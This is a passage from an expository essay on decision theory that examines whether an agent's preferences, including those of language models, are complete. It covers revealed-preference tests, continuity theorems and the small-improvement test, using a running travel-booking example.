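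Suppose a second agent has complete preferences and values the train at exactly 0.53. If the first agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery also has a higher expected utility at 0.53, because that value lies between the other two. The second agent therefore takes the same lottery. If the first agent has a gap, it chooses by expected utility at 0.53, as the second agent does. When the two lotteries tie at 0.53, the second agent is indifferent and can use the first agent's tie-breaking rule. The two agents therefore make the same choices from every pair of lotteries, and from larger menus too.

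The two agents' choices satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. Repeating or reordering the questions does not distinguish the agents. Neither does slightly improving one of the options, because both agents switch from the train to the ticket at the same point. A tester with a record of every choice between lotteries, which no finite test could provide, would still not know which agent had made them. Consistent choices therefore can neither prove nor refute completeness. *Are preferences incomplete?* draws a similar conclusion about people, that incompleteness is an inability to compare options, which choices cannot directly reveal.

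In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved the general result behind this example: any partial order can be extended to a total order, in which every pair is comparable. For preferences, this means that one can always fill the gaps in an incomplete ranking without reversing a strict preference or creating a cycle.

With finitely many options, we can fill the gaps one at a time. We pick any two options x and y with a gap between them and place x above y. Transitivity then requires that everything at least as good as x also go above everything that y is at least as good as. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require y to have already been at least as good as x, and then there would have been no gap. We repeat the step until no gaps remain. For infinite sets, the usual proof relies on the axiom of choice.

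For example, the booking agent strictly prefers a 54% ticket to a 52% ticket and can rank neither against the train. A complete ranking could place the train above both tickets, between them or below both. Each of these three rankings respects the agent's one strict preference, so an agent that followed any of them would appear to have no gaps in its preferences.

Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees a complete ordering, but not one that an expected utility function can represent. One could extend the agent's preferences by placing the train above the 53% ticket, but a 26.5% ticket above a 50% chance of the train. Mixing each option in the first pair half and half with no booking gives the second pair, so this extension violates independence. If an agent settled its gaps this way, a tester could detect the violation, but could not tell whether the agent had gaps or had complete preferences that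 violate independence. The agent that uses 0.53 throughout settles every gap with a single utility function, so its choices would not show even this violation.

### When choices do separate indifference from indecision

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) reject the common belief among economists that preferences revealed by choice must be complete. They show that an observer can sometimes tell from a person's choices whether the person is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Their method compares both options with a third.

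Suppose the booking agent tosses a coin whenever it has a preference gap between options, and the tester repeats each question many times. When the agent chooses between the train and either the 52% or the 54% ticket, it sometimes takes the train and sometimes the ticket. When it chooses between the two tickets, it always takes the 54% one. When all three are on offer, it always takes either the train or the 54% ticket.

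These choices cannot come from an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and varies its choice only among equally good options. Such an agent would have to be indifferent between the train and each ticket, and therefore between the two tickets. But the agent that made these choices always takes the 54% ticket over the other one.

The choices also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the standard consistency condition for choice. Suppose an agent is willing to take x from a menu that also contains y. If it is willing to take y from another menu that contains x, the axiom requires that it be willing to take x from that menu too. The booking agent is willing to take the 52% ticket when the train is available, and it is willing to take the train from the menu of three. It should therefore be willing to take the 52% ticket from the menu of three, but it isn't.

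Eliaz and Ok's weaker condition requires an agent to be willing to take an option x from a menu if x passes a comparison with every option the agent is willing to take from that menu. x passes a comparison with y if the agent is willing to take x from at least one menu that contains y. The 52% ticket passes against the train but not against the 54% ticket, so the booking agent satisfies the weaker condition.

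The method, as Ok and Tserenjigmid explain it, separates indifference from a gap much as Karni and Vierø's definitions do. It counts an agent as indifferent between two options if the agent strictly prefers neither to the other and has the same strict preferences when comparing either one with any third option. The 54% ticket shows that the train and the 52% ticket don't meet this standard, so the agent has a gap between them. If an agent takes exactly those options to which it strictly prefers nothing else on the menu, its choices fit only one preference relation that treats indifference this way.

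The method works only if the tester can find out every option the agent is willing to take. The tester can let the agent select several options at once. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which people could do this. The tester can also repeat the question, but this works only if the agent's choices vary. An agent that settles every gap at 0.53 gives the same answer each time, so each of its gaps looks like a strict preference.

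The tester also needs suitable third options. If the only options were the train and a 53% ticket, and the agent sometimes took each, the method would classify the agent as indifferent because there would be no third option with which to test for anything else.

Even then, the tester has to assume that the agent's choices vary only where it has no strict preference. Suppose an agent values the train at 0.53 but misjudges that value slightly each time, so its estimate varies between 0.51 and 0.55. It would choose among the train and the two tickets just as the coin-tossing agent does, although its underlying preferences are complete. Economists often model choice similarly, with a fixed utility for each option plus a random error. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices from this model always pass their test for a lack of strict preference.

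Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for indifference is stricter, but an agent can pass it without being indifferent between any of the options. An agent passes if there is some complete preference for which the options it sometimes chooses from each menu are exactly the best ones on that menu. An agent that gives every option on every menu some chance always passes, because we can describe it as indifferent between all of them. This matters for language models, which usually sample their answers from a distribution that gives even unlikely answers some chance. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions. If an agent fails a test, its choices must vary for some reason other than the one tested, but passing does not establish why they vary.

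### Preferences as patterns of choice or as states behind it

Whether the agent that settles every gap at 0.53 has complete preferences depends on what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that preferences are just patterns in choice. According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strong version of this view, on which two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. "The agent has complete preferences and values the train at 0.53" and "the agent has gaps and settles them at 0.53" would then mean the same thing. A behaviourist can call the agent's preferences complete without further investigation.

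Mentalists regard preferences as real states that help to produce choices. On their view, the two descriptions of the agent differ in meaning, and the second may be the true one. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma reports that most philosophers who work on decision theory are mentalists, while the behavioural reading is still common in economics.

Dietrich and List argue for mentalism and accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were the only evidence about preferences, preferences could still be something other than choices. Dietrich and List also see no principled reason for economists to exclude other evidence, such as what people say or physiological measurements. They note that instruments have often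 let scientists observe what earlier scientists could only postulate.

Another objection to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If someone eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado, the choice does not reveal a taste for wasabi. Similarly, if the booking agent misreads 53% as 35%, it may take the train even though it prefers a 53% ticket. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) replies that the behaviourist only has to describe the options as the agent understands them, and can still treat the preferences themselves as patterns of choice. Even a behaviourist who tests preferences over lotteries therefore has to check that the agent understands the probabilities.

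The line between the two positions may not be sharp. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* opposes Dietrich and List and criticises the functionalist form of mentalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role. It argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about how an agent is disposed to respond to inputs. Even if this is right, an agent has many dispositions besides those to choose between two lotteries. For instance, it may be disposed to ask the traveller for guidance, or to choose differently after its instructions change.

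Suppose a developer instructs both agents to favour the flight whenever they have no strict preference. The agent with gaps now takes a 52% ticket over the train, which it did not do before, but it still takes the train over a 50% ticket. The agent that values the train at 0.53 has no gaps, so it still takes the train in both cases. A strict behaviourist could say that the first agent's preferences have changed. The mentalist description has an advantage because it predicts which choices will change, provided that the agents follow the instruction as intended.

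The behavioural reading makes completeness easy to establish but not very informative. Suppose that "the agent weakly prefers A to B" means that it sometimes takes A when offered both. Then any agent that always chooses one or the other has complete preferences over such pairs by definition, even if it picks at random. A behaviourist learns more by testing whether the choices satisfy transitivity and independence, and whether they stay the same when the wording or order of the options changes.

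On the mental reading, the agent's preferences can be incomplete, but a forced choice alone cannot show whether they are. The tester needs other evidence, such as what the agent does when it is allowed to leave a question undecided, what it reports about its preferences, or what happens inside it. None of this evidence is decisive by itself. An agent may have learned to say "I can't compare these" in certain contexts whether or not it has a preference, just as it may have learned to name an option when told to.

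### Why numerical scores do not settle the question

One argument that learned systems avoid these problems is based on the numbers they compute. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives a system numerical rewards that measure how well it has done, and many such systems also estimate the total reward they can expect from a situation. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. According to this argument, a system that assigns a number to every lottery must have complete preferences over lotteries, because for any two numbers, one is at least as high as the other.

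It follows only that the *scores* rank every pair of lotteries, which any numbers would do. The length of a lottery's written description also ranks all lotteries, with ties, but no one would call that ranking the agent's preferences. The tester has to show that the scores represent what the agent prefers. The utility theorem doesn't help with this. In *Foundations of Computational Agents*, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the proof assumes completeness and concludes that a utility number exists.

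Scores can also depend on how the tester describes a lottery. "A 53% chance of a seat" and "a 47% chance of no booking" describe the same standby ticket, but a language model receives different text and may compute different scores. Context can also change scores. Suppose a system always scores the 53% ticket at 0.53, but scores the train at 0.51 in conversations about business travel and at 0.55 in conversations about holidays. The ticket scores higher than the train in the first context and lower in the second, so there is no single ranking of the two, even though every score is a number.

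A tester could say that the system has complete preferences that depend on context. The tester could instead attribute a preference to the system only if it holds in every context, so each context plays the role of a committee member in the multi-utility theorem. The system then has the same gap between the train and the ticket as the booking agent. The scores fit both descriptions, so whether the system's preferences count as complete depends on how the tester defines preference.

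Language models pose a further difficulty because their scores are for tokens, not outcomes. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to the answer "flight", 0.35 to "train" and 0.25 to "rail". "Flight" is the most probable single answer, but the two words for the train have a combined probability of 0.60. If the tester asks which option the model would *reject*, a high score for "train" would suggest a preference against the train. A token's score measures how likely the model is to continue the text with that token, and the tester has to infer any preference between journeys from it.

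A reward is part of the training process and ranks behaviour by the trainer's standard. The trained system may not contain that ranking or act on it. An estimate of future reward is part of the system, but it does not necessarily determine what the system does over a longer task. For example, an agent that books travel may search, compare prices, ask a question and run out of time, and a score for one answer covers only a small part of this.

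Several scores can also combine into an incomplete preference. Suppose a booking agent has one component that scores comfort and another that scores reliability. The agent replaces its current plan only if the new plan scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Each component can rank every pair of plans, but if one plan is more comfortable and the other more reliable, the agent keeps whichever it already has. If we infer the agent's preferences from the replacements it would make in either direction, they leave these two plans unranked.

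Even a single, stable score for each lottery does not guarantee completeness. Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss a preference that the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced for people who cannot notice small differences. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only when its score is more than 0.05 higher. It scores a 50% ticket at 0.50, the train at 0.53 and a 57% ticket at 0.57. The agent strictly prefers the 57% ticket to the 50% ticket, but it has no strict preference between the train and either ticket. It is also not indifferent between the train and the 50% ticket in Luce's sense, because the 57% ticket is noticeably better than the 50% ticket but not noticeably better than the train. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, even though each lottery has an exact score.

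The argument from scores can work for some programs. Suppose a programmer writes a planner that stores the values 1, 0.53 and 0 for the three outcomes, correctly calculates the expected value of every lottery and always chooses the lottery with the highest one. A behaviourist would call its preferences complete, and a mentalist could agree, because the number that ranks the lotteries is also the state that produces the choice. But the evidence here comes from reading the code. To make the same argument about a learned system, a tester would have to show that the system contains such a number, that the number depends on the lottery and not on how it is described, and that the number determines what the system does.

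## What the other axioms allow a tester to infer

A tester who cannot determine an agent's preferences from its code has to ask about pairs of lotteries, and even a coarse grid over ten outcomes has billions of pairs. If the agent satisfies transitivity and independence, most of these questions are redundant because one answer determines many others. If it also satisfies continuity, a few answers can be enough to derive completeness for every pair. The derivations are short and valid, but they are hard to use because the tester must already know so much about the agent.

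### From pairs to directions

Suppose the tester asks the booking agent to compare the train with a 53% standby ticket. Switching from the train to the ticket raises the chance of Best by 0.53, lowers the chance of Middle by 1, and raises the chance of Worst by 0.47. Now take two other lotteries, L = (0.465, 0.1, 0.435) and N = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with the chances listed in the same order. Switching from N to L changes them by 0.265, −0.5 and 0.235, which is half the change from the train to the ticket. If the agent satisfies independence, it must rank L against N the same way it ranks the ticket against the train.

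To see why, suppose the agent weakly prefers L to N. By independence, it still does after we mix each with the ticket, giving the ticket a weight of one third. The mixture of the ticket and N is (0.31, 0.4, 0.29), which is the same lottery as one third train and two thirds L. So the agent weakly prefers one third ticket and two thirds L to one third train and two thirds L. Since L has the same weight on both sides, independence lets us remove it, so the agent weakly prefers the ticket to the train. Every step also works in reverse, so a weak preference for the ticket over the train implies one for L over N.

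This is why *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes independence as a cancellation law for comparing lotteries. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, prove more generally that, for any number of outcomes, a comparison of two lotteries depends only on the direction of the difference between them, not on its length or starting point.

On the grid of tenths over three outcomes, the 2,145 pairs lie along only 96 directions, counting a direction and its reverse as one. If the agent prefers Best to Middle and Middle to Worst, 65 of the 96 need no further question, because they only move probability from worse outcomes to better ones. The other 31 trade some chance of the flight for a larger chance of the train, at rates between 1/10 and 9/10. Each is equivalent to comparing the train with a standby ticket whose chance of the flight equals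 that rate. By transitivity, an agent that prefers the train to a 50% ticket also prefers it to every ticket with a lower chance. The tester can therefore start at 1/2 and halve the remaining range with each answer, so five questions cover all 31 rates.

Seven truthful answers, together with two questions about the order of the outcomes, settle all 2,145 pairs. But they are no better evidence of completeness than answers to the full list. The agent that values the train at 0.51 and 0.55 passes both the short test and the long one.

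### The standard gamble

The same axioms can also give a result about every lottery, not only those on a grid. Suppose there are n outcomes and the agent strictly prefers Best to Worst. The "p ticket" is the lottery that gives Best with chance p and Worst otherwise. In a standard gamble, the tester compares a sure outcome x with the p ticket and varies p until the agent is indifferent. Suppose the tester finds such a break-even chance v(x) for each of the n − 2 outcomes besides Best and Worst, and set v(Best) = 1 and v(Worst) = 0. Completeness then follows from transitivity and independence in four steps.

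1. Take a lottery L that gives x with probability q. Independence allows us to replace x in this lottery with the v(x) ticket, and the agent is indifferent between the old lottery and the new one.
2. Repeat the replacement for every other outcome between Best and Worst. Transitivity links the steps, so the agent is indifferent between L and a lottery in which only Best and Worst are possible. Its chance of Best, V(L), is the sum of q(x) × v(x) over all outcomes x, where q(x) is the probability of x under L.
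3. Switching from a ticket with a lower chance to one with a higher chance is a change in the direction from Worst to Best. Since the agent strictly prefers Best to Worst, it strictly prefers the ticket with the higher chance.
4. For any lotteries L and N, the agent is indifferent between L and the V(L) ticket, and between N and the V(N) ticket. If V(L) is higher than V(N), transitivity implies that it strictly prefers L. If the two numbers are equal, it is indifferent.

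The agent therefore ranks every pair of lotteries. For ten outcomes, a tester can infer all of these rankings from eight indifferences instead of asking infinitely many questions. For instance, if the booking agent is indifferent between the train and a 53% ticket, it must prefer a 62% ticket to a coin toss between the train and a 70% ticket.

The derivation does not use the continuity axiom. In the usual proof of the utility theorem, completeness and continuity guarantee that a break-even chance exists. Here the tester finds one for each outcome and infers completeness. The logic is well established, because *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* replaced outcomes with gambles in much the same way, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a computer-checked proof of the utility theorem.

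The weak point is that the tester has to identify an indifference. If the agent with the values 0.51 and 0.55 reports no preference between the train and a 53% ticket, and the tester records this gap as an indifference, the four steps wrongly imply, for example, that the agent strictly prefers a 54% ticket to the train. The tester also has to find the break-even chance exactly. If they halve the range each time, they test only chances whose denominators are powers of two, such as 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8, and never reach 0.53.

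### Break-even chances known only approximately

Suppose the tester has a bracket for each outcome x instead of a break-even chance. The bracket consists of two chances, a(x) and b(x), that are at most e apart. The agent weakly prefers x to the a(x) ticket and weakly prefers the b(x) ticket to x. Both chances are 1 for Best and 0 for Worst.

The replacement argument still works, but it now brackets each lottery between two tickets. Replacing every outcome in L with its lower ticket produces a ticket that is no better than L and has a chance A(L) of Best. Replacing every outcome with its upper ticket produces one that is no worse than L and has a chance B(L) of Best. A(L) and B(L) are the averages of a(x) and b(x), weighted by the probabilities in L, so they too are at most e apart. Let M(L) be their midpoint.

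If M(L) is at least e higher than M(N), then A(L) is at least as high as B(N), because each endpoint lies at most e/2 from its midpoint. This gives the chain

L ≽ the A(L) ticket ≽ the B(N) ticket ≽ N,

and by transitivity the agent weakly prefers L to N. Any two lotteries whose midpoint values differ by at least e are therefore comparable.

The bound is often larger than necessary, because two lotteries may have a lot in common and Independence lets the tester cancel the common part. The tester adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that L and N give to each outcome between Best and Worst. If the sum is s, a difference of s × e/2 between the midpoints is enough to infer a weak preference. The booking agent's bracket runs from 0.51 to 0.55, so e is 0.04. A coin toss between the train and a 70% ticket has the midpoint 0.615, which is only 0.015 above a 60% ticket. The simple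 bound doesn't settle this pair. But the chance of the train differs by 0.5, so the finer bound is only 0.01, and the agent must weakly prefer the coin toss. A 62% ticket is 0.005 away from the coin toss, which is too close for either bound to settle, and the agent does have a gap there.

For ten outcomes and e = 0.01, the tester needs eight brackets. Each starts with a width of 1, and seven halvings reduce it to 1/128, or about 0.008, which makes 56 comparisons in all. Each comparison takes two questions, whether the outcome is at least as good as the ticket and whether the ticket is at least as good as the outcome, for a total of 112. Another 18 questions establish that the agent strictly prefers Best to Worst and that the other eight outcomes lie between them. If the agent says no to both questions in any comparison, the tester has found a gap and can stop. If it says yes to both, the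 tester has an exact break-even chance.

The calculation assumes error-free answers. An agent that answers each question correctly 99% of the time gets all 112 right in about a third of such tests, and an early mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the range. The answers must also be truthful reports of weak preference. If the tester forces a choice each time, an agent that settles all its gaps at 0.53 will produce a narrow bracket around 0.53. That bracket reflects how the agent settles gaps, so the tester can't use it to determine whether the agent has any.

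If the agent answers truthfully, this method finds large gaps quickly. The agent with the values 0.51 and 0.55 prefers the train to a 1/2 ticket and prefers tickets of 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16 to the train. The fifth comparison, at 17/32 or about 0.531, falls inside the gap. An agent with the values 0.501 and 0.504 has a preference in all seven comparisons, and the tester concludes that the train is worth between 0.5 and 0.508. An eighth comparison would find this agent's gap but would miss some narrower ones.

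So the brackets limit the size of gaps but don't exclude them. No gap for a single outcome can be wider than its bracket, and any two lotteries that the agent cannot rank must have midpoints less than e apart. Infinitely many pairs of lotteries are that close. The agent may be unable to rank a morning train against an evening train even if both have the same bracket, since the tester has compared each only with tickets.

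### A complete agent that never reaches indifference

Some agents have no gaps and still fail the exact version of the test. Suppose an agent prefers the lottery with the lower chance of ending up with no booking, however small the difference, and prefers the one with the higher chance of the flight only if those chances are equal. These preferences are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

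This agent's preferences are complete, because any two different lotteries over the three outcomes differ in the chance of Worst or in the chance of Best. They also satisfy transitivity and independence. But when the tester offers the agent the train or a ticket, it strictly prefers the train at every chance below 1 and the flight at 1. There is no break-even chance, because its preferences violate continuity.

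After seven comparisons, the tester has a bracket from 127/128 to 1. An agent with complete preferences that values the train at 0.995 gives the same answers, and so does one with a gap from 0.993 to 0.999. Failing to find indifference is therefore no evidence of a gap. The tester also has to take lexicographic agents seriously, because *Beyond Scalar Rewards* develops an axiomatic framework for them within Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning.

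### How two continuity conditions imply completeness

The lexicographic agent shows that completeness does not guarantee continuity. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that, under certain conditions, a continuous preference must be complete. This theorem explains the booking agent's conflict with continuity. It covers any transitive and reflexive preference with at least one strict preference, over any set of options that is connected, meaning that one cannot divide it into two non-empty open parts. Such a preference is complete if weak preferences carry over to limits and strict preferences survive every small enough change in either option. The triangle of lotteries is connected, so the theorem applies to it.

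*A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, by Giarlotta and Watson, separates the part of the proof that concerns order from the part that concerns connectedness. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y, and consider the set of options that are strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" doesn't enlarge this set, because an option exactly as good as y is strictly worse than x, and one exactly as good as x is strictly better than y. By the condition on strict preference, small enough changes to an option in the set never lead out of it. By the condition on weak preference, the limit of a sequence of options in the set is also in the set. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space have both properties. The set contains x, so it must be the whole space, which means that every option is strictly better than y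 or strictly worse than x.

Now suppose that v and w form a gap, and that v is better than y. By the same argument applied to v and y, w must be better than y or worse than v. The gap excludes the latter, so y is worse than both v and w. The set of options strictly worse than both v and w is again unchanged if "strictly" is replaced by "weakly", because if w were at least as good as an option exactly as good as v, w would be at least as good as v. So neither small changes nor limits lead out of this set. But it contains y and not v, which is impossible in a connected space. If v is instead worse than x, the same argument works with "better" and "worse" swapped.

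Juan Dubra, who had helped to prove the multi-utility theorem, adapted this result to lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, uses two conditions that refer only to mixtures:

- Herstein–Milnor continuity, after the mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor, requires that if the agent weakly prefers a mixture of L and K to N at a series of mixing weights that approach a limit, it also does so at the limit.
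- The Archimedean condition requires that if the agent strictly prefers L to N, it still does so after we mix a small enough chance of any third lottery K into L.

Suppose a preference relation over lotteries is reflexive and transitive, satisfies independence, and ranks at least one lottery strictly above another. By Dubra's theorem, any two of Herstein–Milnor continuity, the Archimedean condition and completeness then imply the third.

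For three outcomes, the wedge of acceptable changes shows why. If the agent has gaps, the wedge is narrower than a half-plane. Herstein–Milnor continuity means that the wedge includes its edges. A change along an edge is then a strict improvement, because the reverse change lies outside the wedge. The Archimedean condition requires a strict improvement to remain one when the change is tilted slightly in any direction, but tilting an edge change outwards, however slightly, takes it out of the wedge. Both conditions can therefore hold only if the wedge is a half-plane, where a change along the edge leaves the agent indifferent. For more outcomes, Dubra uses independence to derive Schmeidler's conditions from the two conditions on mixtures, then applies Schmeidler's theorem.

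Four versions of the booking agent illustrate the result. Two of them have the same pair of values for the train, 0.51 and 0.55, but one follows the unanimity rule of the multi-utility theorem and the other follows Evren's stricter rule.

| Agent | Complete | Herstein–Milnor | Archimedean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the train, 0.53 | yes | yes | yes |
| Two values, at least as high on both | no | yes | no |
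| Two values, strictly higher on both | no | no | yes |
| Lexicographic | yes | no | no |

No row contains exactly two yeses, and Dubra's theorem rules out such a row. The agent that follows the unanimity rule fails the Archimedean condition at the edge of its gap, because it loses its preference for the 55% ticket over the train with any added chance of no booking, however small. The agent with the stricter rule fails at the limit instead, because it prefers tickets of 56%, 55.1% and 55.01% to the train, but not the 55% ticket that these approach.

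Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, call a preference that fails in the first way "fragile" and one that fails in the second "flimsy". They find that theories of incomplete preference generally keep one continuity condition and give up the other. This also happens when the gaps in preference come from uncertain beliefs rather than uncertain values. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example of an incomplete preference, based on a set of probability assignments, that violates the Archimedean condition.

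### Weaker assumptions, the same conclusion

Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, point out that economists use "continuity" for many different conditions. McCarthy and colleagues show that several conditions about limits, including Herstein–Milnor continuity, are equivalent under independence. The differences among conditions about strict preference matter more. The common continuity axiom applies only when the agent strictly prefers lottery L to N and N to a third lottery, K. Dubra's Archimedean condition also applies when the agent cannot compare N and K.

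McCarthy and Mikkola extend Dubra's theorem to infinitely many outcomes. They also show that the common axiom, together with independence and Herstein–Milnor continuity, does not quite imply completeness. For example, an agent might compare two lotteries only if they give the same chance of the train, and then prefer the one with the higher chance of the flight. This agent satisfies all three conditions but has gaps between nearly all pairs of lotteries. Under these conditions, a gap can exist between two lotteries only if no third lottery is at least as good as both and none is at least as bad as both.

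That restriction leaves little room for gaps in practice. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the agent weakly prefers Best to each of the other nine. By independence and transitivity, it weakly prefers Best to every lottery. Any two lotteries then have a common upper bound, so the agent can compare them. Nine answers are enough to establish completeness, whereas the standard gamble needed more than a hundred and could still miss small gaps. The rest of the inference depends on the two continuity conditions.

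Galaabaatar and colleagues do not assume independence, and they assume only part of transitivity. Indifference must be transitive, and an agent that strictly prefers x to y must keep that strict preference when either option is replaced with another that the agent ranks as indifferent to the original. If such a preference is reflexive, includes a strict preference and satisfies versions of both continuity conditions, it is complete and fully transitive. If the agent is never indifferent between two distinct options, the result holds without the remaining transitivity assumptions. In their terms, an agent that satisfies both continuity conditions is consistent if and only if it is decisive.

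### Are the assumptions easier to establish than completeness?

To infer completeness from these theorems, a tester must support other universal claims. Independence covers every triple of lotteries and every mixing weight, and continuity covers infinite sequences of lotteries. Under Dubra's assumptions, an agent that satisfies Herstein–Milnor continuity satisfies the Archimedean condition if and only if its preferences are complete. A tester who seriously suspects gaps in the agent's preferences therefore has just as much reason to suspect a violation of the Archimedean condition, and would beg the question by assuming that condition to prove completeness.

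Topological assumptions such as continuity have empirical implications when combined with other axioms, even though no finite set of observations can refute continuity on its own. Some economists have thought it harmless for that reason. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote Peter Wakker's 1988 remark that topological assumptions are "by themselves" merely technical and have no empirical implications. Schmeidler observed that topological conditions have no intuitive meaning in the behavioural sciences but may imply a very restrictive condition, as they do in his own theorem. Spinu and Wakker (2012) later wrote in *Expected Utility without Continuity* that continuity is less innocuous than some economists have suggested, because it becomes unclear what one can observe about it once other preference conditions are in place.

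Mononen, in *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, gives another example of this hidden content. He considers agents with complete and transitive preferences over monetary lotteries. When comparing two lotteries with the same list of probabilities, these agents ignore any prize that both lotteries offer with the same chance. If their preferences also satisfy a strong form of continuity, in prizes and probabilities together, they must maximise expected utility. This rules out prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people weight probabilities instead of using them as given.

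Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and a 25% chance a weight of 0.29, and values each dollar equally. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth $42 to the agent, so it prefers $50 for certain. If we split the prize into a 25% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $100.01, the gamble is worth about $58 and the agent prefers it to the $50. The agent still prefers the gamble if we add a smaller fraction of a cent, however small, but it prefers the $50 if we add nothing. Although the continuity condition refers to a limit, an ordinary experiment could detect this jump from $42 to $58.

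Independence is easier to test, since a violation can show up in two answers. The tester can ask about two pairs of lotteries with the same direction and see whether the agent ranks them the same way. People often don't, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* names the Allais paradox as the most famous evidence of this. In the standard version, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. These preferences violate independence because in both pairs, switching from the safer option to the riskier one adds 0.10 to the probability of five million, takes 0.11 from the probability of one million and adds 0.01 to the probability of nothing. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found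 that language models do not always satisfy the classical axioms either, though models that reason before answering do better.

If an agent violates independence, a standard gamble can miss the gaps in its preferences completely. For example, an agent might be able to compare any sure outcome with any ticket, and be indifferent between the train and a 53% ticket, but be unable to rank two different lotteries if all three outcomes are possible in both. It would give exactly the answers that the four-step derivation requires, so a tester who asks only about sure outcomes and tickets would never discover that its preferences are incomplete throughout the interior of the triangle. The tester should therefore use some of the questions saved by the shortcut to test pairs elsewhere in the triangle, in directions for which the answers can already be predicted.

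One defence of the shortcut is that a tester may have better evidence for the other axioms than for completeness. That evidence may come from the agent's design. For example, suppose the agent with separate comfort and reliability scores weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when both expected scores are at least as high. Its code then guarantees transitivity and independence but not completeness. A standard gamble is very informative in this case, because the tester can trust the derivation and the agent may still fail the test. For a learned system without such code, the evidence has to come from a theory of how training shapes its choices, or from past tests of independence on similar lotteries. Either source supports the axiom only for the kinds of lotteries it covers.

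The Archimedean condition is harder to defend on such grounds. The comfort and reliability agent violates it whenever the two scores disagree about some pair, even though its code is simple and its scores vary smoothly. McCarthy and Mikkola call their theorem an impossibility result because anyone who accepts incomplete preferences has to give up an assumption that looks plausible in isolation. They mention that one could take the theorem as a new argument for completeness in settings where both continuity conditions are compelling, take it as a new argument against independence, or change how strict and weak preference relate to each other. Giarlotta and Watson cite work by Edi Karni showing that, under some nonstandard definitions of preference, incompleteness is compatible with all the continuity conditions. Galaabaatar and colleagues quote Aumann, who considered the two kinds of continuity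 equally plausible. He found the Archimedean principle very compelling, but he also wanted a theory that could cover lexicographic preferences.

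## Testing with small improvements and sequences of trades

A tester who cannot justify the continuity conditions behind the completeness theorems can instead look for a gap, since a single gap refutes completeness. The small-improvement test looks for one using three comparisons, and it relies on transitivity but not on independence or continuity.

### Three comparisons and one assumption

Let A and B be two options, and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. The test finds a preferential gap if three statements are true of the agent:

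1. It has no strict preference between A and B.
2. It strictly prefers A+ to A.
3. It has no strict preference between A+ and B.

For the booking agent that values the train at 0.51 and 0.55, A could be the 52% ticket, A+ the 54% ticket and B the train.

The agent cannot be indifferent between A and B. If it were, it would weakly prefer A+ to A and A to B, so by transitivity it would weakly prefer A+ to B. If it also weakly preferred B to A+, then by transitivity it would weakly prefer A to A+, which contradicts statement 2. It would therefore strictly prefer A+ to B, which contradicts statement 3. So the agent has a gap between A and B. It also has a gap between A+ and B, because if it were indifferent between those two, it would strictly prefer B to A.

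The proof needs only one consequence of transitivity: if an agent strictly prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, it strictly prefers x to z. An agent that violates this rule can pass the test without having a gap. Luce's agent, which ignores score differences of 0.05 or less, could be described either as having gaps or as being indifferent between options with similar scores, in which case its indifference is not transitive. So the three statements show only that the agent violates either completeness or transitivity.

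The improvement also has to be the right size. If the tester improves the 54% ticket to 56%, the booking agent strictly prefers the improved ticket to the train, so the test misses the gap between the train and the 54% ticket. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) calls any lottery that the agent prefers to X a sweetening of X, and any lottery to which it prefers X a souring. An agent that lacks a preference between two lotteries is indifferent only if this lack of preference is sensitive to all sweetenings and sourings. A tester can therefore establish a gap by finding one sweetening that makes no difference, but can't establish indifference without ruling out every such sweetening and souring.

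### Vague preferences and conflicting reasons

The test comes from a debate about value. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that the mark of incommensurability between two options is that neither is better, and some third option is or could be better than one of them but not the other. Chang developed the idea into the small-improvement argument. In her best-known example, a person judges that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better than the other. The person also judges that a slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee.

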